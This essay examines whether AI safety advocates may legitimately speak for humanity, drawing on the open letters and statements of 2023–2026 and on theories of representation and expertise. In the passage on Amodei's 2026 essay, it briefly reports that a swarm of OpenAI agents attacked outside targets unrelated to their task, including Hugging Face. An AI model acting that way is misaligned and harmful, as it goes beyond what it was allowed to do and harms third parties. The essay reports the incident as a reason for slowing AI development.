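# Who may speak for humanity on AI risk: the expertise, legitimacy and accountability of safety advocates

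## The demands made in humanity's name and the dispute over them

Since 2023, researchers, company staff and campaigners who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have published collective statements. In these, they call on companies and governments to slow AI development, prohibit some of it, or prepare ways to slow it later. The signatories often write as "we", often meaning the public or all of humanity. Critics on the left, on the right and inside the movement dispute their right to speak for others.

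On 16 November 2025, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast Anderson Cooper's interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he had always argued for regulation. Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to the chief executive of the rival company OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reported the exchange for Fortune the next day.

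Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) responded to the interview by dismissing Amodei's case as self-serving, arguing that rich companies can afford rules that keep smaller rivals out. The conservative site Townhall returned to the exchange a year later, on 30 November 2026, with Bolt's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), whose headline presents the answer as an admission and adds "Here's Why That's OK".

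### The advocates and their terms

A safety advocate is anyone who publicly presses for action against catastrophic risks from AI. Some are academics, such as Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. Others work for the companies that build AI, from junior researchers to chief executives like Amodei. Some have left those companies. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril", as Rogelberg reported. Others campaign full-time, many of them at non-profits such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. These groups overlap. Max Tegmark, for instance, is president of the Future of Life Institute and a professor who does AI research at MIT. Much of the money and many of the staff for AI safety work have come from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to choose how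 to do the most good. But people well outside the movement have also signed the statements.

Safety advocates worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that build them, and they worry more about what it may become. Superintelligence is AI that would outperform humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Pacing, a term that spread in the summer of 2026, means deliberately slowing improvements in AI capabilities without stopping development. Advocates chose the term partly to avoid "pause" and "shutdown".

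### Six statements, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 on steering powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published the first of the six in March 2023. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not agree to it quickly. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed when Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March. The count later reached 31,810.

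A passage on authority in the letter anticipates Cooper's question by more than two years. After asking whether to automate away all the jobs and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization", the signatories declare: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." They are less clear about who should make the decisions instead. They write that powerful systems should be developed only once "we are confident" of their effects, but they don't define "we". They ask policymakers for new regulators, liability rules and research funding, but they want AI laboratories and independent experts to write the safety protocols and outside experts to oversee the result. They don't propose a vote or any other way of consulting the public.

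The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence. Its signatories hold that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and they list that danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble is more than twice as long. In it the Center explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to make it common knowledge how many experts and public figures share that concern, so the names mattered more than the wording. Time reported that the signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's best-known pioneers. The organisers confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according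 to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The sentence has no addressee and proposes no measure, which helps explain how the heads of three competing laboratories could all sign it.

By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute was asking for much more. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify which scientists count or how to measure buy-in. The strength of the demand is also open to dispute. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as only a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense.

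The institute had sought a broader range of signatories this time. The version of its press release now online, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists Bengio, Hinton and five Nobel laureates. It also lists Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories early on, and the total has since reached 134,015.

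In this press release Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, also made the most direct claim by an advocate to speak for everyone. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," he said, adding that the institute had asked and that people found it unacceptable. The institute had commissioned a poll of only Americans. In it, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark restated the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which does not follow, because respondents who did not endorse the status quo may simply have been unsure.

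*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, is a political programme. The Future of Life Institute lists it among its own open letters. Its signatories include 313 organisations and 908 individuals, among them Bengio, Bannon, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Its 33 principles include the superintelligence prohibition with the same two conditions, mandatory off-switches, a ban on legal personhood for AI, pre-release testing of chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Under one principle, changes that AI brings to work, society and civic life "require democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree".

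The declaration's preamble credits these views to "a remarkably broad coalition", and the organisers again attached a poll. Of the 1,004 likely American voters surveyed, 80 per cent preferred human control with strong oversight to fast and lightly regulated AI. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, backed the spirit of the principles but issued its own supplement, which argued that workers must have a say in when and how companies develop and deploy the technology. It also asked for a formal workers' voice inside AI research and development, which the main text does not provide for.

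On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone, and that society may one day need the option to buy time. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

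The signatories of this letter claimed to speak only for themselves, and they were a small minority of the staff at their companies. A copy of the launch list, posted online by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Close to half of them, 533, were Anthropic staff, while 330 were from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had passed 1,200 when Fortune (2026) reported on it a day later, and Willison later recorded 1,324. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that the signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz adds that the most prominent people signed at a much higher rate.

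The signers agreed on little beyond the text. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a deadly race and must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, signed while opposing a stop and promised to fight any permanent pause. Mowshowitz praises the drafting because people with very different views of the danger could all accept a request to prepare. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, thought the compromise went too far and accused the signatories of playing down the danger. Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, somebody would close it at once, and the engineers would look bad if their joint statement opened with the better commutes the bridge might bring.

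In September 2026 Amodei went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down now (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that, since about that summer, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The other was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei writes that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how stronger ones might go wrong.

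Amodei's essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents; Anthropic immediately committed to this. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent this. Last, democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the second step "Democratic Coordination", but "democratic" there describes the countries where the companies are based. He does write that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation. Politicians split over the essay and the employees' letter on pacing. Congressman Gottheimer backed the letter in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the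 Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), while President Trump rejected calls for more oversight after Amodei's essay, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026).

### Warning, advising, demanding, deciding

These statements contain several different acts, which people on both sides of the dispute tend to conflate. Soares's bridge helps to separate them. An engineer who tells drivers that the bridge may fall is warning them, and they can still cross. An engineer who tells the council, when asked, which repairs would work is giving advice. An engineer who organizes a petition to close the bridge is making a demand, which presses an authority for a particular outcome but leaves it free to refuse. Whoever puts up the barrier makes the decision for every driver, including those who would have chosen to cross.

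Legitimacy is the quality that makes it right for a person or body to speak or decide for others. A decision that binds other people requires it, but someone can give an honest and well-founded warning without being elected. Advice and demands fall somewhere in between, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much legitimacy they require.

The extinction statement is almost entirely a warning. The pause letter, the superintelligence statement and the declaration are demands, and the employees' letter is a mild one. Amodei's essay contains warnings, demands and a decision, because as chief executive he can give evaluators access to Anthropic without asking anyone outside the company.

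Cooper's question was about deciding. Amodei and Altman make decisions for other people whenever their companies train or release a model, whether or not they sign statements. Answering "no one" therefore concedes a point about the power of AI executives, but leaves open whether Amodei may warn the public or ask Congress for a law. A campaigner at a non-profit has no comparable power over what gets built, so critics who put Cooper's question to campaigners must also show that a demand can in effect be a decision.

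A demand made in humanity's name usually includes a plan for who decides afterwards. If governments adopted the superintelligence statement, scientists and the public would each hold a veto over a technology that affects everyone. Under Amodei's second step, a handful of companies would help decide how fast their own industry may move.

### What advocates offer as their title to be heard

Standing is the right to have others take up one's warning, advice or demand. Advocates claim it on four grounds, usually several at once.

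Expertise is the most common claim to authority. The press release for the superintelligence statement introduces Bengio as the world's most cited AI scientist, and the extinction statement was from the start a display of expert names. The *Pacing the Frontier* signers rely mostly on a separate claim, inside knowledge. They work with systems and plans that outsiders have not seen, and a recruiter or an account executive at Anthropic can have some of that knowledge without being a scientist. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signers, concluded that the public and policymakers cannot decide about the pace of AI unless companies give them the information. The jobs that give signers this knowledge also pay them in salaries and shares, which raises the question of their independence.

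Advocates can claim to speak for the people affected, as the AFL-CIO's institute did for those whose jobs are at stake. Extinction would affect everyone alive, so that risk gives an advocate a right to be heard, but no greater right than anyone else has. Finally, advocates can claim public agreement, citing polls and signature counts. Polls are much better evidence, since people who sign a petition have selected themselves. The Future of Life Institute's running total for the superintelligence statement includes at least 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

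### Three objections

Critics say the advocates are not experts on the question. They argue that forecasting what a technology that does not yet exist will do to a whole society takes different skills from building a neural network, and that neither a Nobel prize nor a senior post at an AI company qualifies someone to do it. Reason magazine made this argument against Amodei's prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, citing labour-market statistics and economists. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked the evidence itself, accusing Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" when it reported a cyberattack by hackers who had used its model. Actors, broadcasters and a duke have also signed the statements, and critics say they bring fame but no relevant knowledge.

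The signatories put themselves forward or were invited by an organiser, and the people in whose name they write did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. Even 134,015 signatures are a tiny number beside a world population of more than eight billion, and the polls that advocates cite as the voice of humanity included only Americans. Unlike a legislator, the president of a non-profit who misjudges what humanity wants does not risk being voted out at the next election.

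Critics also object that safety advocates would be deciding for everyone else. Slowing AI would harm people who never agreed to it. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, some patients will die because of a delay. Critics see such a decision as both technocracy (rule by experts instead of citizens or their elected representatives) and paternalism (interfering with people's choices, without their consent, for their own good). They also fear that a body strong enough to hold back every frontier company in the world would be hard for anyone else to restrain. Mowshowitz, who supports the employees' letter, reports that many opponents cry "international tyranny" when anyone even lays the groundwork for such an agreement.

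## Political theory: speaking for people who did not choose you

Critics who complain that nobody chose the safety advocates are relying on a theory of representation in which authorisation and accountability entitle a person to speak for others. People authorise someone by giving that person the right to speak or act for them. Accountability is their power to question, sanction or remove that person afterwards. Elections provide both. Montanaro writes in *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* that, on most standard accounts, someone who speaks for others without either is acting undemocratically, even if the results are good.

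In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the classic modern treatment, Hanna Pitkin discussed authorisation and accountability but thought them insufficient. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, reports her definition that to represent people is to serve their interests while staying responsive to what they want. A legislator who wins an election and then ignores the voters is authorised but represents them badly.

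Safety advocates meet neither of the two formal conditions, as their critics say. They do a little better on Pitkin's fuller definition, because if the danger is real, pressing for action on it is in everyone's interest. But that definition also requires responsiveness, so there must be some way for people's wishes to change what the advocate does, and a non-profit's donors have a better one than the public.

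Applied strictly, though, the standard account allows nobody to speak for humanity, because there is no worldwide election that could authorise them. Congressman Gottheimer, who backed the employees' letter on pacing, has a mandate from one district in New Jersey. The account also disqualifies the company heads who say that humanity will benefit from their products. Several theorists have therefore asked what would make an unelected speaker's claim better or worse.

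### Claims and the people they describe

The political theorist Michael Saward observes that people constantly claim to represent others, both inside and outside parliaments. The anti-globalisation protesters at Genoa, for example, claimed before Western governments to stand for the oppressed. Saward calls this a representative claim and gives it five parts. A maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is related to a referent. The referent is the actual people, and the object is the maker's picture of them. When a member of parliament tells a constituency "I stand for the hard-working families of this town", the families are the object. The referent is the people who live in the town, some of whom will not recognise themselves in that description.

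A claim to represent people succeeds only as far as they accept it. They can also "read back", Saward's term for disputing how the speaker portrays them and asking what right the speaker has to tell them what they want. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed voters as deeply concerned about immigration, but on Saward's reading a large part of the audience did not accept the portrayal. Saward concludes that representation is never fully achieved, and that there are only claims and the ways people receive them. This account explains how unelected people come to represent others, but Saward says it is more a tool for interpreting claims than a standard for judging them. Saward comes closest to offering a standard in an openDemocracy article, which suggests asking what the people described make of the claim and whether they have a chance to make counter-claims.

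The philosopher Linda Alcoff thought that portraying others could itself do harm. In a 1991 essay, *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, which Saward quotes, Alcoff argues that people who speak for others, or merely about them, help to construct who those others are rather than simply discovering and reporting it. If listeners never hear from the others directly, they have only the speaker's version. Alcoff did not conclude that everyone should speak only for themselves, since that would leave some people with no one to take up their cause.

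Laura Montanaro keeps the two standard conditions but does not require an election. Montanaro thinks self-appointed representatives such as Oxfam can represent people democratically, though they do not always do so. The test compares the affected constituency, the people whose interests are at stake, with the authorising constituency, the people who in practice empower the speaker, for instance by joining or giving money, and can withdraw that support. The more the two coincide, the more democratic the representation. A charity for the poor that answers only to rich donors has the wrong authorising constituency. Montanaro's *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination* also argues in favour of such speakers that people may first come to see themselves as affected by an issue because somebody claimed to speak for them, and can then accept or reject the claim.

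### Judging advocates by their power

Jennifer Rubenstein thinks representation is the wrong place to start. *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (Rubenstein 2014) is about large international aid and human rights organisations, about which The Economist once asked "Who elected Oxfam?" Most of them deny representing anyone. In one survey Rubenstein cites, fewer than a tenth claimed to speak for the global South or its organisations. Taking that denial at face value would let them say anything they liked about what poor people want. But if the audience alone decides whether they are representatives, the organisations have no say in which standards apply to them. Much of what advocates do, such as publishing research or pressing governments to keep their promises, is not representation at all.

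Rubenstein proposes to judge them instead by how they use "quasi-governmental power", meaning the power to shape what coercive institutions do, directly or through public opinion. The main example is Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010. It required companies to show that their minerals either came from outside the Democratic Republic of Congo or had not contributed to the conflict there. Two campaign groups, the US-based ENOUGH and the British Global Witness, wrote the section with John Prendergast of the International Crisis Group. Rubenstein also holds that the two groups helped shape the list of speakers at a later official hearing, though ENOUGH denies any involvement in the event. Academics and activists in the United States and Congo had warned that mining companies would leave the country and put tens of thousands of miners out of work. Rubenstein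 judges that this largely happened, but ENOUGH disputes this.

From this case, and from a gentler one in which Oxfam and three Ghanaian groups attacked Ghana's health insurance scheme, Rubenstein draws four principles:

- Advocates should not significantly undermine the basic interests of any poor or marginalised person, and the expected benefits of their policy to such groups should outweigh the expected harms.
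- They should displace affected people, and those people's more legitimate representatives, as little as possible.
- They should keep to a minimum their capacity for arbitrary interference, meaning the capacity to affect others significantly without pressure to take those people's interests and preferences into account.
- They should be wary of offering weaker partners deals that those partners accept only because past or present injustice has left them nothing better.

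These are in rough order of importance, but Rubenstein does not treat them as a strict ranking. Severe displacement can be worse than a modest harm to someone's interests.

Oxfam had little capacity for arbitrary interference in Ghana, even though no Ghanaian could vote it out, because the government, press and civil society argued with its report rather than simply obeying it. The Congolese had no such chance to argue in Washington.

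Wendy Salkin returns to representation in *Speaking for Others* (2024), but on her account the speaker need not choose the role. An informal political representative is anyone whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on a matter fit for broad public discussion, although no systematic procedure selected that person. A resident who makes a personal complaint at a council meeting becomes the neighbourhood's representative if the councillors hear it as the neighbourhood's complaint, even if the resident never wanted the role.

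This lets the representative influence what the audience believes about the group, and Salkin lists the ways this can go wrong. Representatives can misstate what the group wants or make a divided group look unanimous. They can draw attention to themselves instead of the group. The journalist George Monbiot complained that the singer Bono had become the voice of the poor for world leaders, who then did not invite the poor. Representatives can also concede too much. In 1895 Booker T. Washington told an audience in Atlanta that agitating for social equality was folly, and W. E. B. Du Bois later objected that white Southerners had been only too glad to settle for the little Washington asked. Nate Soares makes a similar complaint about the employees' letter on pacing, arguing that a mild request from prominent insiders can lead politicians to think nothing more is necessary.

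In *Democracy within, justice without*, Salkin (2021) sets out duties for representatives of oppressed and marginalised groups. "Democracy within" is the duty to consult the people they speak for, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate dissent. "Justice without" is the duty to use their position before an audience to oppose the injustice the group suffers. If the two conflict, democracy within takes priority unless there is a special justification, so a good cause does not ordinarily excuse a representative from consulting the group.

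### Testing one sentence

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes the sentence "Humanity must remain in control." Saward's scheme divides this sentence into the following parts.

| Part of the claim | In this sentence |
|---|---|
| Maker | The people who drafted and signed the declaration |
| Subject | The signatories, presented in the preamble as "a remarkably broad coalition" |
| Object | Humanity as a single party that has control now and shares an interest in keeping it |
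| Referent | More than eight billion people, who disagree about AI and have very unequal control over it |
| Audience | No addressee is named, but the demands are for laws, and the accompanying poll covered only American voters |

The signatories might reply that they are just stating a principle and do not claim to represent anybody. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes between representing people by acting for them and representing them by portraying them as something. The signatories can deny doing the first, but they still do the second, because the word "remain" portrays humanity as already in charge of its affairs. A worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm may feel that other people are in control and that he or she never was.

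The claim fails on the standard account. A few endorsers do have electorates, such as the American Federation of Teachers and Konstantine Anthony, a councillor in Burbank, California. But those electorates chose people to represent teachers and to help run a city, not to speak for humanity.

Saward asks who has accepted the claim, and acceptance has several layers. The maker of a claim asks people to see themselves as part of the group, to agree with the picture of it, and to let the maker speak for them. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) put pairs of opposing statements to likely American voters in February, before the declaration came out in March. Majorities favoured human control, which is some evidence that Americans accept the picture. But a voter can prefer human control without agreeing that Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon may speak for him or her. Even some supporters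 have responded to the claim with reservations or additions. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a published reservation that the provisions on liability and competition need more work, and the AFL-CIO's technology institute wrote its own supplement on workers.

The declaration does worse on Montanaro's comparison of the authorising and affected constituencies. Its endorsers include groups from Spain, Estonia, India and the United Arab Emirates, so the authorising constituency is not entirely American. But the affected constituency is everyone alive, and almost none of them have heard of the declaration, so it has a very poor claim to speak for humanity, even though its claim to speak for its endorsers is decent.

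The coalition fares better under Rubenstein's principles, at least within the United States. It can only press Congress to act, and AI companies with far more money press the other way. The declaration would also leave some later decisions to others, because it makes public support a condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence and requires democratic support for major social changes. These checks limit the coalition's capacity for arbitrary interference. A theory of advocacy cannot settle whether a ban would harm the basic interests of the poor, because that depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be and how much good it would do them.

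On Salkin's account, if legislators or journalists start treating the coalition as the voice of humanity, its members acquire duties whether they like it or not. Publishing the text, the names and at least one reservation counts in their favour. A poll is a limited form of consultation, since respondents choose between statements that somebody else wrote. The preamble also risks making a divided group look unanimous. It sets the coalition against "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and leaves out the many people who would like AI to develop quickly but have no wish to replace anyone. Salkin wrote the duties with marginalised groups in mind. Humanity as a whole is not such a group, so the duties apply best to speaking for those parts of humanity that have no other spokesman.

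### People who cannot answer

Foreigners, children and future people are all part of "humanity", and none of them can vote an American advocate in or out. The reasons and possible remedies differ for each group.

Foreigners can speak for themselves if somebody asks them. Many democratic theorists accept some version of the all-affected principle, which Hayward (2024), in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*, states roughly as follows: people should have an equal hand in shaping the collective norms that significantly affect them. By this standard, a poll of Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population, cannot show that humanity agrees to a ban. The principle doesn't favour the companies either, since they have not asked Nigerians or Indonesians whether to build superintelligence. An advocate can use it to demand that more people take part in the decision,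 but not to claim in advance what they would decide. In the Congolese example, Americans argued over an American law, with all the usual checks of American politics, but most of the harm fell on people who lived elsewhere.

Children can speak too, even if they cannot vote. Salkin counts Greta Thunberg as an informal representative of Generation Z before the United Nations, and Malala Yousafzai as one for Pakistani schoolchildren. When children grow up, they can also repudiate what older people said in their name. Advocates are then held accountable late, but it may still be in time to change a policy.

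Future people can do none of this. Saward mentions theorists who would extend representation to them through stewardship, and Andrew Dobson's proposal for proxy representatives in legislatures. Living people would still have to pick the proxies, so in Montanaro's terms the authorising and affected constituencies could not overlap at all. Because future people cannot read back, anyone can describe them in whatever way suits their argument. A supporter of a ban can say that future people want to exist, and an opponent can say that they want the cures and wealth a ban would delay.

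An advocate is safest attributing as few preferences to future people as possible. Whatever they want, they will be better able to get it if they are alive and can still undo what earlier generations did. The declaration includes a similar principle, which opposes AI development that severely limits humanity's future options. This is a better argument than any claim to know what future people will want, but it has limits. It assumes that the danger is real, which has to be shown with evidence. Philosophers also disagree about whether people who may never exist can have any claim to be brought into existence. Finally, delaying AI would do irreversible harm to any patient who died waiting for a treatment it would have made possible.

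### Whose harms the advocates voice

Some of the sharpest critics of the safety movement also work on the dangers of AI. They object that advocates who speak for all of humanity speak over the people whom AI already harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, replied to the pause letter within days of its release in March 2023. They argued that it dwelt on hypothetical risks and neglected the harms of systems already in use, and that the people most affected by those systems should have a say. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in Science that July, argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide for everyone which harms count.

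Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, explain the reasoning behind such criticism. Safety researchers present their priorities as impartial, but critics see a narrow group, largely secular white men with elite educations, whose priorities reflect their own lives. Critics argue that people who are unlikely to be denied a job, a loan or their liberty by a faulty algorithm can easily regard extinction as the main problem, because it is one of the few AI harms that would affect them. Bristow and colleagues stress that they are describing stereotypes, and that the two camps overlap and agree on a good deal, including the need for regulation. They also report the safety side's reply that attending only to present harms could mean working on minor problems while ignoring a coming catastrophe.

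Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied to the one-sentence extinction statement on the day it appeared. They objected to ranking extinction risk as a global priority when other harms were more urgent, though they did not call it impossible. They asked for more power for groups missing from what they called "this AI power list", and thought the public should first decide whether "there is, anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all". The superintelligence statement of 2025 and the declaration of 2026 have since included a similar demand, which suggests that the two sides are closer on this point than they sound.

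AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, put the objection in more philosophical terms in a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Müller and Spielkamp describe an "illusion of neutrality". Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a campaign against it appears to take no political side. Yet if one multiplies even a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future lives, the product outweighs any present injustice, and claims of dignity or rights drop out because they are hard to quantify. Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to a method that settles in advance whose problems come first. This objection is weaker against the many advocates who expect a catastrophe within their own lifetimes, because their case does not depend on counting future generations.

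The objection applies much less to the declaration than to the pause letter, but it still applies. Megan Garcia, who sued the company behind a chatbot after her teenage son's suicide, signed the declaration, as did actors, audiobook narrators and parents' groups. Several of its principles address harms that are already happening to children and chatbot users. But none of the 33 principles mentions bias or discrimination, the subject for which many of the movement's critics became known. A coalition that ranges from Bannon to Susan Rice may have found it hard to agree on that subject. If so, the breadth that lets the coalition claim to speak for humanity also kept some people's concerns out of the text.

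### Does a warning need a mandate?

Advocates can reply to these objections that a person who smells smoke in a theatre does not need the audience's votes before shouting. Extinction would kill the advocates too, so they can warn of it as members of humanity without claiming to represent it.

This is right for a plain warning, and none of the theories here counts against it. Silencing everyone without a mandate would mainly protect whoever is causing the danger. Advocates still have to take some care over how others hear them. If Salkin is correct, experts who speak only for themselves can still become representatives once officials treat their warnings as the public's view, and saying "I speak only for myself" does not undo that. But the remedy is to correct the officials, and perhaps to suggest other people they should hear.

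The reply weakens once advocates do more than warn of the danger. Calling extinction "a global priority", as the 2023 statement does, compares it with other people's problems, and expertise on AI does not tell anyone how to weigh them. Even when everyone shares a danger, measures against it can harm some people more than others. Rubenstein quotes Michael Edwards on the campaigners who protested against trade rules in Seattle. If they were wrong, Edwards argues, farmers who had never heard of them would suffer the consequences. Similarly, a ban on superintelligence would harm someone with an incurable disease more than it would harm a healthy professor in Massachusetts, if AI could have found the cure. Advocates may still demand the ban, but they owe a hearing to the people it would harm, and in a working democracy those people have some chance of getting one.

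The reply does not justify a claim about what humanity wants, which needs evidence from the people concerned. Nor does it answer the charge of displacement. ENOUGH and Global Witness could have said that they never claimed to represent Congolese miners and were only offering expert advice on an American law. Rubenstein argues that the miners would still have had a complaint, because people who knew the mines better had been trying to speak while Congress listened to the two groups instead. An AI safety group that drafts a bill or recommends the witnesses is open to the same complaint, even if everything it says about the danger is true.

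## Political theory: what expertise entitles a person to decide

Defenders of democracy have objected in two ways to giving experts the final say over political decisions, as a surgeon has in an operating theatre. Some doubt that any group of experts knows enough to rule. Others say that even if experts did know enough, their knowledge would not entitle them to rule. On this second view, safety advocates could be right about both the danger of AI and what to do about it, and that still wouldn't give them the right to decide.

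### The case for guardians

Plato, in *The Republic*, wanted philosophers to rule because they alone understood what was good for the city. One argument for such rule is that political decisions, like medical ones, can be matters of life and death, and patients want a doctor's diagnosis rather than a vote. The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), called this kind of rule guardianship. Guardians are a small elite who claim to know the public good and to have the virtue to pursue it, and who do not answer to the people they govern.

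*Las armas nucleares*, a lecture Dahl gave in Chile, is based on his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. He chose nuclear policy because he thought the case for guardianship was strongest there. Few people understand nuclear weapons, and no other government decision could kill as many people as the decision to use them.

Dahl begins with the questions weapons experts would have to answer. May a country threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight? Which targets may it aim at, when even a strike on military bases would kill millions of civilians? Could surrender ever be better than fighting on? Dahl observes that even the harshest critics of the American Catholic bishops, who wrote a pastoral letter on the ethics of nuclear war in 1983, agreed that such decisions need moral as well as technical judgement. Knowing how missiles work does not give specialists moral judgement, and Dahl suspects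 that planning for nuclear war may even dull their moral sense, because they can find the moral questions too disturbing to think about.

He also thinks the technical judgement is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on hunches about how the world tends to work. When the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics predicted on common-sense grounds that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did. By the mid-1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads.

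Risk further weakens the case for rule by experts. Dahl imagines two strategies for dealing with the threat of nuclear war. The first has a good chance of preventing war for ever, but if it fails, nearly every American dies. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill only about a quarter of the population. Experts can try to estimate the chances, but Dahl says their expertise can't determine which gamble a country should take.

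Guardians would also need to stay virtuous. A democracy that delegates a task to officials can take the task back, whereas guardians would hold their authority permanently, and the people's only remedy would be revolution. Dahl draws on the record of twentieth-century regimes that claimed to know the common good, and concludes that an imperfect democracy is a misfortune for its people but an imperfect authoritarian government is abominable.

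This argument works better against permanent guardians than against relying on experts. Dahl concedes that democratic ideas would also look poor if judged by their worst abuses. Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's arguments altogether, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of, and also questions universal suffrage. In practice, democracies have also left control of nuclear weapons to very few people. Dahl wrote in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Van Buuren, in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, points out that every American president since 1945 has had sole legal authority to start a nuclear war.

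Dahl's nuclear experts already held power. In AI, the heads of the frontier companies are closer to that position than any campaigner.

### Correct, but not the boss

Dahl's argument would lose much of its force if somebody really did have all the knowledge and virtue that guardianship requires. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund argues that even this person would have no right to rule. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better judges of them, but he calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that those people have authority over everyone else. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon, for example, knows more than the patient, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

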